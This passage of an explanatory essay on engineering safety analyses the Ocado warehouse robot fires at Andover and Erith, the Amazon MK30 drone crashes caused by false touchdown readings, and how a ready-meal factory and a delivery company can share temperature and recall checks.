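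Ocado's statement does not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. Fleet control may have reserved the same part of the grid for two robots. One robot may have reported the wrong position, or its brakes may have failed. Each possibility calls for a different repair, as with the two accounts of the death at Goseong. The reserved routes, reported positions and brake commands would probably be enough to identify the cause, but neither the statement nor these two news reports include them. The Erith collision therefore does not show that fleet control software is unsafe, or that it has since been fixed.

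ISO 3691-4 may not cover robots that run on a grid. It lists "bots" among its examples, but according to ANSI it excludes trucks guided solely by rails or other mechanical means, which could include these robots.

### What the fire service found at Andover

Much more is known about an earlier fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover, because the local fire service reviewed video from inside the building. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives this sequence for the night of 5 February 2019:

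1. At 01:41, an electrical arc started a fire while a robot was charging. According to BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*, the robot's plastic lid caught light.
2. The automatic detection system, which sampled the air for signs of fire, did not detect it.
3. At 02:15, an engineer noticed the fire. Staff tried to put it out themselves and did not yet call the fire service.
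4. At 02:26, the sprinklers came on. Staff later turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly.
5. About an hour after the fire started, staff turned the sprinklers back on and called the fire service.

Firefighters worked for four days, but the building was a total loss. The burning goods were deep inside a grid that people were never meant to enter.

The sprinklers were meant to control a fire until firefighters arrived. In contract terms, their guarantee assumed that somebody would call the fire service promptly, and the call depended on a detector that failed. Testing the detector directly with smoke at the height of the robots might have exposed the problem beforehand. The later shutdown was a different kind of failure, because the sprinklers were working but people could turn them off too early. A warehouse should let anyone start the sprinklers, but only the fire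 service should decide when to stop them.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Presentation* (2019), published two months later, confirms that the late call and the shutdown contributed to the fire's growth. It also concludes that, given those factors, firefighters could not have saved the building. The fire service was judging its own work, and its conclusion does not settle what an earlier call would have achieved.

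| | Andover, 2019 | Erith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fire | Electrical arc during charging, at night | Collision of three robots, in the afternoon |
| Detection | An engineer, after 34 minutes | Not described in Ocado's statement |
| Sprinklers | On after 45 minutes, then off for five | Activated |
| Damage | Total loss | Under 1% of the grid, according to Ocado |

Ocado credits the better result at Erith partly to measures it introduced after a safety review in 2019. Logistics Manager reported that after Andover, Ocado had also planned to add heat sensors to the grid for unchilled goods. The measures may well have helped, but two fires aren't enough to tell how much, because the fires began differently and a daytime fire with 800 people in the building is more likely to be noticed early.

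### Two drones that registered a landing in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed four minutes apart at a test range in Oregon. Each was returning to land when it cut power to all six propellers, one at about 66 m and the other at about 56 m. Nobody was injured.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, attributed the loss of power to an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. In a statement to the New York Post, quoted in DroneDJ (2025), the NTSB also said that the drones had "erroneously determined they had touched down". Software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander also registered a false touchdown 25 years earlier.

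Sources disagree about whether rain contributed. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, a Bloomberg report carried by SupplyChainBrain, cites NTSB documents in reporting that the update made the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser light, more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The final report is probably more reliable on the weather. Both articles report that the altitude reading was wrong and that new software was involved.

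Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had left a second kind of sensor out of the newer MK30. The previous model, the MK27, had two *squat switches*, metal prongs underneath that the ground pushed in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. At 66 m neither switch would have been pressed, so the false lidar reading would not have been enough to confirm a landing.

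Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than earlier models, and that it was irresponsible to assume a different system would have prevented an accident. The last point is fair in general, because switches can fail too, and two jammed with mud would outvote a correct lidar. But if Bloomberg's source described the vote correctly, an unpressed switch would have been independent evidence against the mistake that destroyed these drones. Amazon now says it uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it declined to describe how they work, so outsiders can't tell whether those inputs share a weakness.

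Cutting a drone's motors in the air can't be undone, so the software should require different kinds of evidence before doing it. One simple additional check is how long the descent has taken. If a drone descends at 3 m/s (an illustrative figure), it needs 22 seconds to come down from 66 m, so a landing signal after two seconds must be false. This check would not catch an altitude reading that drifted down gradually at a believable rate. Stricter conditions also make the drone more likely to miss a real landing and keep its propellers spinning on the ground, where somebody may walk up to it.

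The second crash raises a harder problem because the fault appeared during landing. The obvious response to an unexplained crash is to recall every drone with the same software, but recalled drones have to land and could fail the same way. A safe state cannot rely on the function that has failed. A team testing new landing software could keep the old version on board as a fallback, much as in the Simplex architecture.

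In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes. The second struck while the crane's operator was investigating the first impact. Closing the route as soon as the first drone lost contact could have kept the second away, if the message had reached it in time. In November, another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away after dropping a package. A count of completed deliveries would not show this accident.

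### Handoffs between companies

The ready-meal factory can inspect every machine and order any test until it dispatches the tray. It then loses control of the tray to the delivery company, which has its own machines, software updates and standard for acceptable risk.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations for software agents: one organisation governs all of them, several organisations share agreed rules, or nobody is in charge. A box of chilled meals can pass through all three. The manufacturer governs everything up to the factory's loading door, and a commercial agreement with the delivery company covers the van. At home, the customer's refrigerator may read the label with software that neither company has tested.

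Two companies can each pass their own tests and still deliver unsafe food. Suppose laboratory work shows that a meal is safe if it spends no more than two hours in total above 5 °C. If the factory and the delivery company each keep it above that temperature for 90 minutes, both are within the limit, but the total is three hours. To prevent this, the companies can allow themselves an hour each, or send the running total with the meal.

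The agreement between them should cover at least:

- the measured temperatures and times, with units, because a record that only says "pass" depends on a limit the other company may not know
- the faults that each company has injected into its own system, and which ones its checks missed
- notice of any software or equipment change that affects the handoff, early enough to repeat the tests
- the names of people on each side who can stop deliveries at any hour

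Delivery companies may refuse to share test results, for commercial reasons or because the results are embarrassing. The factory can then run its own test by sending its staff boxes with hidden temperature loggers. If 300 boxes all arrive cold, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such boxes arrive warm. This is slower and less informative than seeing the delivery company's results, and it will miss a problem that occurs only on the hottest day of the year. Its advantage is that the delivery company can't choose which results to show.

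Checks by separate companies are not always independent. If a factory and a delivery company download product information from the same database, a wrong allergen entry passes both barcode scans. Both companies may also use the same model of scanner with the same faulty update.

Financial incentives can weaken the checks further. Reid and colleagues warn that misaligned incentives create new failures when several organisations share a system. If the delivery company has to pay for every warm box it reports, it has a reason to measure less often. A fairer rule would charge the company more for a missing reading than for a warm one. When the two companies' thermometers disagree at the loading door, the box should wait for a third measurement, and the companies can settle who pays afterwards.

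Machinery law makes somebody responsible for robots that work together as one machine, but a factory and a delivery company's van do not normally count as one machine. Even a good agreement between the two companies leaves one exposed to the other's faults. Ocado's Erith warehouse also fulfilled online orders for the supermarket Morrisons, so a collision between Ocado's robots there disrupted a service that Morrisons customers relied on.

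The companies can test the whole arrangement with a practice recall. The factory picks one tray that left the previous day and asks where it is, how warm it has been, and which other boxes travelled with it. If the delivery company needs until the following afternoon to answer, a real recall would be too late for many customers, who would already have eaten their meals.
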